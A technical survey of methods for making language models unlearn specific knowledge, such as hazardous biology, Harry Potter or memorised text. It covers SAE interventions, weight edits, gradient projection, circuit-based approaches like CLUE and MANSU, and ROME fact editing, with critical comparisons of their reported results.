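Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They picked features that were often active on the forget set and rarely active on Wikipedia. Setting one such feature to zero had almost no effect. On one question, the model gave the right answer a probability above 99% until the researchers set the feature well below zero. At about −20, the model was just as confident in a wrong answer.

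Forcing a feature below zero removes it and also adds a large vector pointing the other way. To test whether the direction of that vector mattered, Farrell and colleagues used the biology features to decide when to intervene, but pushed on random features. Gemma-2-2B then forgot much less, while the older Gemma-2B forgot just as much. In Gemma-2B, the biology features may therefore have served only to detect biology, and any large disturbance would have caused the forgetting.

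Intervening on several features at once made Gemma-2-2B forget roughly as much as RMU did. The model lost more accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions than it did under RMU, but its prediction loss on web text rose less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve a great deal.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, changed the way of intervening. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, their method computes

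$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\text{some selected feature is active at token } t]$$

and compares it with a threshold, usually the value that only 5% of retain-set texts exceed. Below the threshold the model runs as normal. Above it, the method forces all the selected features to a large negative value at every token.

They tested this on the 522 WMDP biology questions that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. Accuracy fell from 100% to 29.6%, not far above guessing, while the model kept 99.3% of its accuracy on a similarly filtered set of MMLU questions. With about the same loss of MMLU accuracy, RMU left biology accuracy at 50.0% and Farrell and colleagues' method left it at 59.2%.

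Those MMLU questions were about history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a method that ruined every answer about biology, including introductory virology, could have scored just as well. Much of the improvement also came from the threshold. When Muhamed and colleagues removed it and intervened wherever a selected feature appeared, strong interventions lowered MMLU scores again. The method seems to succeed largely by detecting prompts about biology, which is easier than separating two kinds of biological knowledge.

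Their other benchmark is a better test of separation. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the Harry Potter novels, then tried to make it forget the novels but keep what it knew from a fan wiki. Its score on knowledge of the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, and its score on the wiki rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU barely changed either score. Verbatim recall was harder to suppress, falling only from 15.8 to 8.7. The model had also just acquired this knowledge through fine-tuning, and it isn't clear that knowledge from its original training would separate equally well.

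All these interventions are applied while the model runs and don't change its weights. That may be acceptable when a company serves the model and controls what runs alongside it, which is the setting Muhamed and colleagues designed their relearning tests for. But they can't protect a model whose weights are public, since anyone can run it without them. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that hazardous-biology answers suppressed in this way remained almost fully recoverable from the model's internal state.

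### Erasing features from the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, make the change permanent with a method called PISCES. An MLP block's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so an autoencoder trained on the outputs can decompose the value vectors as well. The researchers look for features that promote tokens related to a concept, such as Harry Potter, and weed out the bad matches by hand. If $m_f^i$ is the activation of feature $f$ in value vector $i$, PISCES edits the vectors in which $m_f^i$ is at least a fraction $\tau$ of its highest value in any vector, and sets

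$$m_f^i \;\rightarrow\; -\mu \max_j m_f^j$$

where $\mu$ controls the strength of the edit. It then converts the result back into an ordinary value vector. It leaves the other vectors alone because every conversion introduces a small error.

The team erased 11 concepts from each of two models and tested the models with open-ended questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. For the last column, the team fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, excluding passages that contained the answers.

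| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

The "Similar topics" column matters most for entanglement. For Harry Potter, it includes questions about *The Lord of the Rings*. In Gemma, PISCES preserved seven points more than RMU, although the confidence intervals overlap. In Llama, the two methods were practically tied on everything except relearning. PISCES did much better there, but relearning still restored more than half of the original accuracy.

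PISCES also depends on the autoencoder having a clear feature for the concept. It did best on concepts such as golf and baseball and worse on uranium, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use it to remove hazardous knowledge. Selecting many features tended to lower MMLU scores, probably because the conversion errors add up. PISCES edits only MLP blocks, so it would miss any knowledge stored in attention heads.

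### Splitting up the weights themselves

Autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, and transcoders use functions that differ in form from the network's own. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to know which weights to change. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights directly.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for components that add up to the network's weights. That condition is too weak alone, because components unrelated to how the network works could also satisfy it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps two other conditions from that paper: the network should need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible.

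Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the idea up to a whole language model, though a very small one, with four layers and 67 million weights. Their method, VPD, approximates each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

where every term has the same form as $u_1 v_1^{\top}$ in the example of two abilities. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network predicts which terms the model needs at each token. During training, VPD ablates the others, wholly or partly, and searches for the combinations that would do the most damage. If the output survives even those, the model probably didn't need the ablated terms.

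Many of the resulting terms have recognisable roles, and in attention layers they typically span several heads, so analysing whole heads would have mixed them together. However, some sets of supposedly unneeded terms wreck the output when they are removed together. In a search for damaging combinations, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues regard some of these combinations as rare edge cases that a useful description can ignore, but they think the method could be considerably more robust.

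As a proof of concept, they edited one term by hand to change which emoticons the model predicts. This shows that a term can be used to control behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether editing terms can remove a body of knowledge while keeping related knowledge.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, put both VPD and PISCES through a more demanding comparison. When PISCES beats RMU, the reason could be the features it finds or simply the kind of edit it makes. Comparing it with untargeted edits, or with edits at randomly chosen sites, helps distinguish the two. Each of the four localisation methods that Proud and Fram tested either failed to beat an untargeted baseline or gave inconclusive results against random sites. Inconclusive results don't refute a method, and the models were small, but the benefit of finding the right features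 or terms remains unproven.

Proud and Fram also found that models which refused direct questions or ranked completions badly could still recognise the right answer when the question took another form. All the PISCES accuracies above come from open-ended questions, so they may overstate how much the models forgot.

### Separating memorised text by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divide weight matrices by the curvature of the loss, without looking for concepts. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research had found sharp curvature around individual memorised examples. But each example has its own sharp direction, so averaging over many examples makes these directions look nearly flat, while directions that many inputs share stay curved.

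To estimate this average, the team ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2, an open model, and recorded the inputs $a$ to each matrix and the loss gradients $g$ at its output. Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ those of $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$. The matrix then splits exactly into

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

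and the curvature along each term is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The edit keeps the most curved terms until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for $G$, and 3 and 1 for $A$. The four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, so keeping at least 75% of the total means keeping the first two terms and deleting the others.

Merullo and colleagues edited MLP matrices in three of the later layers of the 7-billion-weight model and measured how often it still reproduced memorised text.

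| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Learned mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The learned mask, an existing unlearning method, is trained on a forget set of memorised passages. It worked on passages of that kind but did poorly on the quotations, which it had not been trained on. The curvature edit needs no forget set, though the team did use memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

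The edit in the last row did about as well as the curvature edit, which somewhat weakens the case for curvature. It drops the directions in which a matrix has its smallest singular values and uses no data about the loss. The curvature edit had a clearer lead in the 1-billion-weight model, which recited 27.7% of the quotations after that edit and 39.6% after the other, at similar perplexity.

The edit also damaged some abilities much more than others. Afterward, the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy was 95% to 106% of its original level on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source to consult, 74% to 86% on factual questions without a source, and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It still recalled most common facts, but its accuracy at naming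 a company's chief executive dropped by 78%.

The method separates widely used directions from narrowly used ones. It can't distinguish a rare fact that someone wants to delete from one that someone wants to keep, so it is better suited to reducing recitation in general than to removing a particular capability. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorised text permanently, and they expect that some of it could resurface with further training.

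### Training models with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train a model to be less tangled instead of untangling a finished one. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. Unlike gradient routing, which directs chosen data to chosen weights during training, their method doesn't determine where any particular ability ends up.

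They trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. One model needed 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Performance on a task stayed intact when they deleted everything outside its circuit, but dropped severely when they deleted the circuit itself.

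Removing the main parts of the quotation-mark circuit could affect something else, because they have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the task uses only 9 of them. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over nodes that also had other functions. The main experiments don't include unlearning, so we don't yet know how much such a model could forget without losing other abilities. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some further reason for optimism. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of the weights in a dense model.

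Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect them ever to match the most capable dense models.

They have instead begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with simple maps that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they altered the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change back to the dense model. The dense model was reading a string that opened with a double quote, and it became much more likely to close the string with a single one. This method changes the dense model's activations, not its weights, so using it to remove knowledge would have the same weakness as switching off features at run time.

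## How can shared components be sorted into forget, retain and conflict?

A component shared by the forget and retain circuits is not always a conflict component, because an editor may be able to break the unwanted capability elsewhere and leave the shared component alone. This depends on how each circuit uses its components, especially on whether one component can take over when another is disabled.

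*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats this sorting as a logic problem that a computer can solve. The same team had already developed a way to label the connections in a circuit as AND, OR or ADDER relations, and CLUE uses those labels to decide which components to change. The final version appeared in 2026, but the figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

### Two circuits, one formula

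CLUE's components are MLP blocks and the query, key and value matrices of attention heads. The query and key matrices together determine where a head attends. CLUE first runs Edge Pruning separately on the forget set and the retain set. Chen and colleagues search by both corrupting and restoring activations so that they can label the relations in each circuit.

The second step gives each component a variable, which is 1 if the editor should leave the component alone and 0 if she should change it. Each relation then becomes a set of clauses, or conditions that must all hold. If component $D$ needs both $A$ and $B$, the clauses are

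$$(\neg A \vee \neg B \vee D) \wedge (A \vee \neg D) \wedge (B \vee \neg D)$$

where $\neg$ means "not", $\vee$ means "or" and $\wedge$ means "and". The first clause forces $D$ to be 1 when $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and the other two stop $D$ from being 1 when either of them is 0. If $A$ or $B$ is enough for $D$, the clauses are

$$(A \vee B \vee \neg D) \wedge (\neg A \vee D) \wedge (\neg B \vee D)$$

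Let $\Phi_f$ and $\Phi_r$ be the clauses for the forget and retain circuits, and let $o_f$ and $o_r$ be the circuits' outputs. CLUE combines them into

$$\Phi = \Phi_f \wedge \Phi_r \wedge \neg o_f \wedge o_r$$

The last two terms require the forget output to be false and the retain output to be true. A component in both circuits has only one variable, so it must take the same value in both.

The third step is to search for values that satisfy every clause. Programs called satisfiability solvers do this routinely for very large formulas. If a solution exists, components with value 1 are retain components and those with value 0 are forget components. If none exists, the solver searches for the assignment with the fewest contradictions, and components that can't take a consistent value are conflict components.

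### An example with three components

Suppose the retain circuit is $B$ AND $C$. Setting $o_r$ to 1 reduces its clauses to $B \wedge C$, so both components must be 1.

If the forget circuit is $A$ AND $B$, setting $o_f$ to 0 reduces its clauses to $\neg A \vee \neg B$, so at least one of the two must be 0. The shared component $B$ has to be 1, so $A$ must be 0. Changing $A$ is enough to break the forget circuit, so $B$ causes no conflict.

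If the forget circuit is $A$ OR $B$, the clauses reduce to $\neg A \wedge \neg B$, so both components must be 0. $B$ now has to be 0 for forgetting but 1 for retention, so it is a conflict component.

| Forget circuit | Retain circuit | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ AND $B$ | $B$ AND $C$ | forget | retain | retain |
| $A$ OR $B$ | $B$ AND $C$ | forget | conflict | retain |
| $A$ AND $B$ | $A$ OR $B$ | forget (or retain) | retain (or forget) | not used |

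The circuits in the first two rows contain the same components, so a measure of overlap would give both pairs the same score even though only one has a conflict.

The last row, one of Chen and colleagues' examples, has two solutions. The editor can change $A$ and keep $B$, or change $B$ and keep $A$. The label "forget" therefore doesn't always describe a property of the component itself, because the solver may simply have picked one of several solutions. In this case, whichever component is labelled "forget" was also a backup for the retained ability, which now depends on the other component alone.

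### Why ADDER relations create conflicts

Suppose two components feed an ADDER relation and each adds 1 to the output. If the model should forget that output, CLUE requires the editor to change both components, as for an OR, because changing only one would leave half of the output. If the model should keep the output, CLUE requires the editor to keep both components, as for an AND, because losing either would halve it.

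A component that feeds an ADDER in both circuits will be in conflict unless the editor can break the forget circuit elsewhere. This could be common for facts, since Chughtai and colleagues found that several independent mechanisms add up in favour of the right answer.

The rule is also stricter than it needs to be. Halving a hazardous capability might be enough to stop the model from answering, and a retained ability might survive a small loss. The formula treats any change to a component as complete removal. A weight matrix that holds two abilities in different directions would therefore count as a conflict component, even though an editor who knew those directions could remove one ability and keep most of the other.

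### What CLUE achieved

CLUE first trains the forget components for one pass over the data, using only the forget loss, which rewards the model for answering forget-set questions with a refusal such as "I don't know". It then trains the conflict components for five passes, using both the forget loss and the retain loss.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to remove Zephyr-7B's knowledge of the WMDP cybersecurity questions. Their retain set was SST-2, short texts that the model has to label as positive or negative. They compared CLUE with training all the weights on the same kind of forget loss, and with several other localisation methods. The strongest of those other methods was from *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and it scores individual weights.

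| Method | Weights changed | Forget efficacy | SST-2 accuracy | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0.445 | 0.727 | 0.624 |
| All weights | 100% | 0.672 | 0.632 | 0.352 |
| WAGLE | 90% | 0.708 | 0.771 | 0.384 |
| CLUE | 58% | 0.733 | 0.910 | 0.388 |

Forget efficacy is the share of cybersecurity questions that the model gets wrong. Random guessing would give 0.75, so CLUE removed nearly all of the model's ability to pick the right answer. CLUE also had the best score in the other two columns.

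But general utility, an average of 12 scores on other tests, fell sharply after CLUE, from 0.624 to 0.388, which was only 0.004 higher than after WAGLE. Accuracy on MMLU, one of the 12, was 23.9% after CLUE, no better than guessing, and 31.1% after WAGLE. When Li and colleagues applied CUT to the same model, its MMLU accuracy fell only to 57.0%, though they used Wikipedia as the retain set, which covers far more than sentiment. Even so, CLUE's MMLU result makes it hard to call the method precise.

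The SST-2 column is also misleading as a measure of retention. Accuracy rose from the original model's 0.727 to 0.910, so it partly measures what the model learned from training on the retain task. The effect was even larger with Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. When Chen and colleagues used it as the retain set, accuracy on their own test questions rose from 72.9% to 99.2%, but the same model scored 61.0% on the version of Winogrande in a standard evaluation toolkit. The model had probably learned the format of the retain set more than it had preserved or improved the underlying skill.

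Some of the collateral damage comes from using such narrow retain sets. Chen and colleagues also tried combining up to ten tasks. As they added tasks, general utility rose and forgetting weakened, as one would expect if each new task turns some forget components into conflict components. It took about seven tasks to match the general utility they got with MMLU as the retain set. With MMLU, CLUE still forgot more than WAGLE and kept nearly as much.

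None of these retain sets tests the hardest kind of separation, because sentiment, pronouns, logical entailment and Boolean expressions have little to do with cybersecurity. A practical unlearning method would have to remove knowledge of attacks while keeping knowledge of ordinary network administration.

### How good is the sorting?

In the experiment with SST-2, only 3.7% of components were forget components before unlearning, and 44.2% were conflict components. CLUE could train the forget components without regard for the retain set, but not the conflict components, which were about twelve times as numerous. Nearly every MLP block contained conflict components, which fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that every MLP block appeared in every circuit they studied.

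The shares for hazardous biology were almost the same as those for cybersecurity:

| Retain set | Cybersecurity: forget | Cybersecurity: conflict | Biology: forget | Biology: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 15.66% | 32.29% | 15.62% | 32.31% |
| SST-2 | 3.74% | 44.21% | 3.85% | 44.08% |
| Entailment | 4.98% | 43.09% | 5.02% | 43.06% |
| Boolean logic | 3.90% | 44.09% | 3.95% | 44.12% |

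Equal shares suggest, but don't prove, that the components are largely the same. The most likely explanation is that the two forget circuits consist largely of components the model uses to answer multiple-choice questions in general. If so, many of them shouldn't be called "forget components", because they aren't specific to hazardous knowledge. This would also help explain why the model did so badly on MMLU afterwards.

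The ablations give CLUE some support. When Chen and colleagues trained the whole model in the second stage instead of only the conflict components, SST-2 accuracy fell by 26 percentage points and general utility by 5. When they skipped the first stage, forget efficacy fell by 4.5 points and the other scores hardly changed. So restricting the training reduced collateral damage, and the small group of forget components contributed to forgetting. But the preprint doesn't compare CLUE with training the same number of randomly chosen components. Training fewer weights tends to do less damage wherever they are, so the ablations can't show that CLUE's logic is a reliable way to select the right components.

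Denser circuits, which reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully, also led to more forgetting. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that better circuits make for better unlearning. But a denser circuit also lets the optimiser change more weights, which might itself increase forgetting. CLUE also finds its circuits only once and can't follow them if they move during training, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness.

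### Comparing the forget and retain losses

Other methods sort weights without finding circuits. WAGLE asks how the forget loss would change if a weight changed and the model then readjusted to do as well as possible on the retain set. Let $\epsilon$ contain a multiplier for each weight, so that a vector of ones leaves the model as it is and a zero deletes a weight. Jia and colleagues define the effect of $\epsilon$ as

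$$\ell_f(\epsilon \odot \theta^*(\epsilon)) - \ell_f(\theta^*(\mathbf{1})), \qquad \theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \ell_r(\epsilon \odot \theta)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own factor, and $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ are the forget and retain losses. Refitting a language model once for every weight is impossible, so they estimate the effect from gradients at the original weights.

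Importance for general ability is a poor guide on its own to which weights unlearning should change. The WAGLE paper describes an earlier test that used a pruning method to pick the weights that matter most for the model's overall performance, then ran NPO on those weights alone. Forgetting on TOFU got sharply worse as the share of weights shrank, so the weights that carry the unwanted knowledge were evidently not just the generally important ones. The paper reports better unlearning with WAGLE's scores on both TOFU and WMDP, and with several forget losses.

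However, a single score for each weight can hide a conflict. If a method adds a weight's effects on the forget and retain losses, a weight with large, opposite effects can get the same score as one that affects neither. This is a better argument for treating the two losses separately than the one in *CLUE*, which is that the gradient of the joint objective isn't a linear combination of the separate gradients. At any one setting of the weights, the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so that claim is true only of training runs that have diverged.

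MemFlex, from Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, keeps the two gradients apart. For each question in the forget set, it replaces the answer with a random one and computes the gradient that would teach the model this wrong answer. It averages five such gradients to get $G_f$ and does the same with the retain set to get $G_r$. It then trains only those modules $i$ for which

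$$\cos(G_{f,i},\, G_{r,i}) < \mu \quad \text{and} \quad \|G_{f,i}\| > \sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are thresholds. If the two gradients point the same way, an update that scrambles the forgotten answers will also scramble the retained ones. The second condition drops modules in which forgetting calls for little change.

Consider an invented example with three modules of two weights each and $\mu = 0.9$. In the first module, the forget gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the retain gradient is $(4, 3)$, so the cosine is 0.96 and MemFlex skips the module. In the second, the forget gradient is the same but the retain gradient is $(4, -3)$, so the cosine is 0 and MemFlex trains the module. In the third, the cosine is also 0, but the forget gradient is only $(0.03, 0.04)$, so MemFlex skips the module for any reasonable $\sigma$.

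Tian and colleagues tested MemFlex on facts to forget and facts to keep about the same people, which matches the problem of entanglement much more closely than CLUE's retain sets do. They taught two seven-billion-parameter models about invented authors, then tried to remove each author's parents, email and street address while keeping details such as genre and awards. A second test used copyrighted books, where the model had to stop producing revisions and sequels but continue to write reviews. Across both tests, MemFlex improved combined success at forgetting and retention by an average of 8%. On the private facts, it was the best at retention but only moderately good at forgetting.

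One would expect that pattern from a method that avoids shared modules. If the same module stores the email address and the awards, and their gradients point in the same direction, MemFlex won't update that module.

Region subtraction, which Wei and colleagues used in 2024, has a similar limitation. It finds the weights that matter most for a harmful behaviour and removes from that set those that matter most for general utility. The remaining weights should be safe to change. This works in the example where the forget circuit is $A$ AND $B$, because $A$ remains and changing it is enough. In the example where the circuit is $A$ OR $B$, subtraction protects $B$, so the model can still produce the unwanted answer through $B$ alone. CLUE would instead train $B$ on both losses, which risks some damage but may let the optimiser separate the two uses.

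### Steering updates around retained data

Instead of deciding which components to change, an editor can restrict the direction of the change. Suppose that fine-tuning would add $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that retained inputs occupy at that layer. If the editor adds $\Delta W (I - P)$ instead, a retained input $x$ lies entirely within those directions, so

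$$\Delta W (I - P)\,x = 0$$

and the layer's output for $x$ doesn't change. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, use this idea to keep small, low-rank updates out of the subspace of the retain set. The price is that the update can only act on whatever part of a forget-set input lies outside that subspace. If hazardous and benign biology occupy the same directions, little or nothing is left to edit.

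Other methods apply the projection to gradients. PCGrad, a technique for training a model on several tasks, removes the part of one task's gradient that works against another's. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the forget and retain gradients, giving priority to retention. After unlearning hazardous biology, the model kept 44.6% of its MMLU performance with the ordinary combination, 94.0% with PCGrad and 96.0% with the paper's method. These gains came from how the optimiser combined the losses and didn't require locating knowledge in the model.

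*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* concentrates on the retained examples that are most at risk. It divides the retain set into adjacent examples, which are closely related to the forget set, and remote ones. The first stage raises the forget loss while holding the loss on remote examples steady, and it allows the adjacent examples to suffer. The second stage repairs them with the update

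$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g_{\text{adj}} - \mathrm{Proj}_V\, g_{\text{adj}})$$

where $g_{\text{adj}}$ is the gradient of the loss on adjacent examples, $\eta$ is the step size and $V$ is the space spanned by the gradients for the forget set and the remote examples. If $g_{\text{adj}}$ is $(3, 4, 1)$ and $V$ contains the first two directions, the update uses only $(0, 0, 1)$. To a first approximation, this repairs the adjacent examples without affecting the other two groups.

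The approximation holds only for average losses, and in practice the model began to recover forgotten examples. Repairing the adjacent examples also lowered the loss on forget-set examples that resembled them, while the loss on other forget-set examples rose and kept the average steady. Two examples with losses of 5 and 5 have the same average as two with losses of 0 and 10, but in the second case the model has recovered one of them completely. The paper therefore penalises changes in the whole distribution of losses. It sorts the losses from before and after the repair, pairs them in order and measures the distance between them. In this example, the distance is 5, although the average is unchanged.

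The penalty can also make the model worse at what it should retain. In a test on images, the model had to forget aquarium fish and still recognise other kinds of fish. Without the penalty, its accuracy on the forgotten training images rose to 19%, compared with zero with the penalty. But the penalty also lowered its accuracy on new images of other fish, from 87% to 78%.

In the only language experiment, a classifier based on RoBERTa had learned to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ groups as normal. The aim was to undo this without harming its judgement of harmless sentences about the same groups. On test sentences, the rate of this error fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 86% on the harmless sentences and stayed at about 85% on the rest. A rival method that adjusts conflicting gradients had an error rate of 20%, with accuracy of 84% on the harmless sentences and 86% on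 the rest, so the advantage is modest. Correcting one label in a two-way classifier is also far easier than removing a body of knowledge from a model that generates text.

### Combining a circuit with protected weights

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, combine localisation with a form of projection in a method called MANSU. It first uses EAP-IG on 50 forget-set questions to rank the MLP blocks and selects the top few. It then estimates how sensitive the retained data are to each weight $\theta_i$ in those blocks:

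$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

MANSU freezes the 1% of weights with the highest values and trains the others by gradient ascent on the forget set, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on MMLU questions. Sadhu and colleagues describe the freezing as an approximate projection and prove that a true projection within a circuit gives a tighter bound on the retain loss than one across the whole network. But freezing individual weights can't protect a direction spread over many weights that each matter only a little.

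The last step is meant to make the forgetting survive quantisation. Developers often store each weight with only four bits, which means rounding it to one of 16 levels. Sadhu and colleagues found that the changes made by other unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between levels, and they argue that rounding erases such changes. MANSU therefore enlarges every change that is smaller than the gap until it is as large as the gap. (An appendix also describes this step as cancelling the small changes, which would be a different procedure.)

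The argument overstates the problem. Suppose that a change is 1/400 of the gap. Most weights will round to the same level as before, but about one in 400 will be close enough to a boundary to tip over, and it will then move by a whole gap. On average, the change survives, though with a lot of added noise. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology fit this better than they fit complete erasure:

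| Method | Forget-set accuracy | Same, after rounding to 4 bits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | not tested | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 50 points, and rounding restored only 5 of them. MANSU's accuracy fell further after rounding, as intended. NPO's accuracy also fell further, and its results were close to MANSU's in every column even though it doesn't use a circuit. Sadhu and colleagues write that NPO achieved half as much forgetting as MANSU, which doesn't match these figures.

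MANSU was also less selective than its MMLU score suggests. On WMDP biology questions that the researchers had assigned to the retain set, accuracy fell 24 points, from 76.3% to 52.3%, compared with 33 points on the questions to be forgotten. Sadhu and colleagues themselves say a successful method should keep performance on the retain set within 2 points of the original. MANSU seems able to separate hazardous biology from general knowledge, but unable to separate one set of WMDP questions from another.

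Sadhu and colleagues also rerun EAP-IG after unlearning, to see whether the forget circuit has changed or the model has merely stopped giving the answer. They add up the changes in the edges' scores and divide by the original total, so zero means the circuit is intact. MANSU scored 1.14. A variant of NPO scored 1.43, but it also cut MMLU accuracy to 29.5%, so a high score can reflect widespread damage. They therefore recommend also checking that activations outside the circuit have changed little. MANSU did best on that check among the methods that had substantially changed the circuit.

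Unlike the CLUE preprint, *Forgetting That Sticks* includes a random control. Replacing the circuit with randomly chosen weights raised forget-set accuracy from 43.0% to 50.0% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 57.3% to 47.0%. Using the lowest-ranked blocks gave even worse results on both. Removing the protection for sensitive weights barely changed forgetting but lowered MMLU accuracy to 44.9%. Both the choice of blocks and the protection seem to help.

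However, the random control used only one random selection, and another ablation gives reason to doubt the whole set of ablations. Without the final enlarging step, MMLU accuracy was 47.1%, ten points lower than with it. But MANSU enlarges the changes only after training, and it saves only versions of the model whose MMLU accuracy has fallen by at most 8 points, so the model should have scored at least 52.3% before this step. It is also hard to see why enlarging millions of small changes would restore the model's general knowledge.

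## Does knowing where a fact is recalled help to change it?

Causal tracing suggests that GPT-style models recall many facts in their middle MLP blocks, at the last token of the subject. If those blocks also store the facts, rewriting their weights should change the model's answers. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The edits worked very well, but later experiments cast doubt on whether tracing contributed to their success.

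### Writing one fact into a weight matrix

ROME changes one matrix $W$, the second weight matrix of a single MLP block. It treats $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values, where a key here is the whole vector of neuron activations entering the matrix and a value is the vector that comes out.

Suppose we want to change a model's output so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. Meng and colleagues first find the key for the subject, $k_*$. They run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", record the activations entering $W$ at the last token, and average them.

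The second step is to find a value $v_*$ that represents the new fact. An optimiser searches for the vector that, when the block outputs it at that token, makes "Paris" most likely. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the landmark as a tower after the edit.

The third step is to store the new pair while disturbing the old ones as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values already in the memory, the problem is

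$$\min_{\hat W}\; \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Without the constraint, $W$ is assumed to be the best solution already, so a change $\Delta$ adds exactly $\|\Delta K\|^2$ to the error. Minimising this under the constraint requires $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, where $C = KK^{\top}$ and $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be determined. Solving for $\Delta$, and then choosing $\Lambda$ to satisfy the constraint, gives

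$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The change is a column times a row, so the edit has rank one. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

Suppose, for example, that $k_* = (1, 1)$, $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and $r = v_* - Wk_*$ is the correction needed. The formula then gives $\Delta = r\,(0.2,\ 0.8)$. The new key receives the full correction, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, but a key along the first direction, which existing knowledge uses heavily, receives only a fifth of it. Ignoring $C$ would have split the change evenly between the two directions and done more damage to existing knowledge overall.

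Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact with GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they paraphrased the prompt. For similar subjects, where the old answer was still correct, it was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% on the edited prompts, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects.

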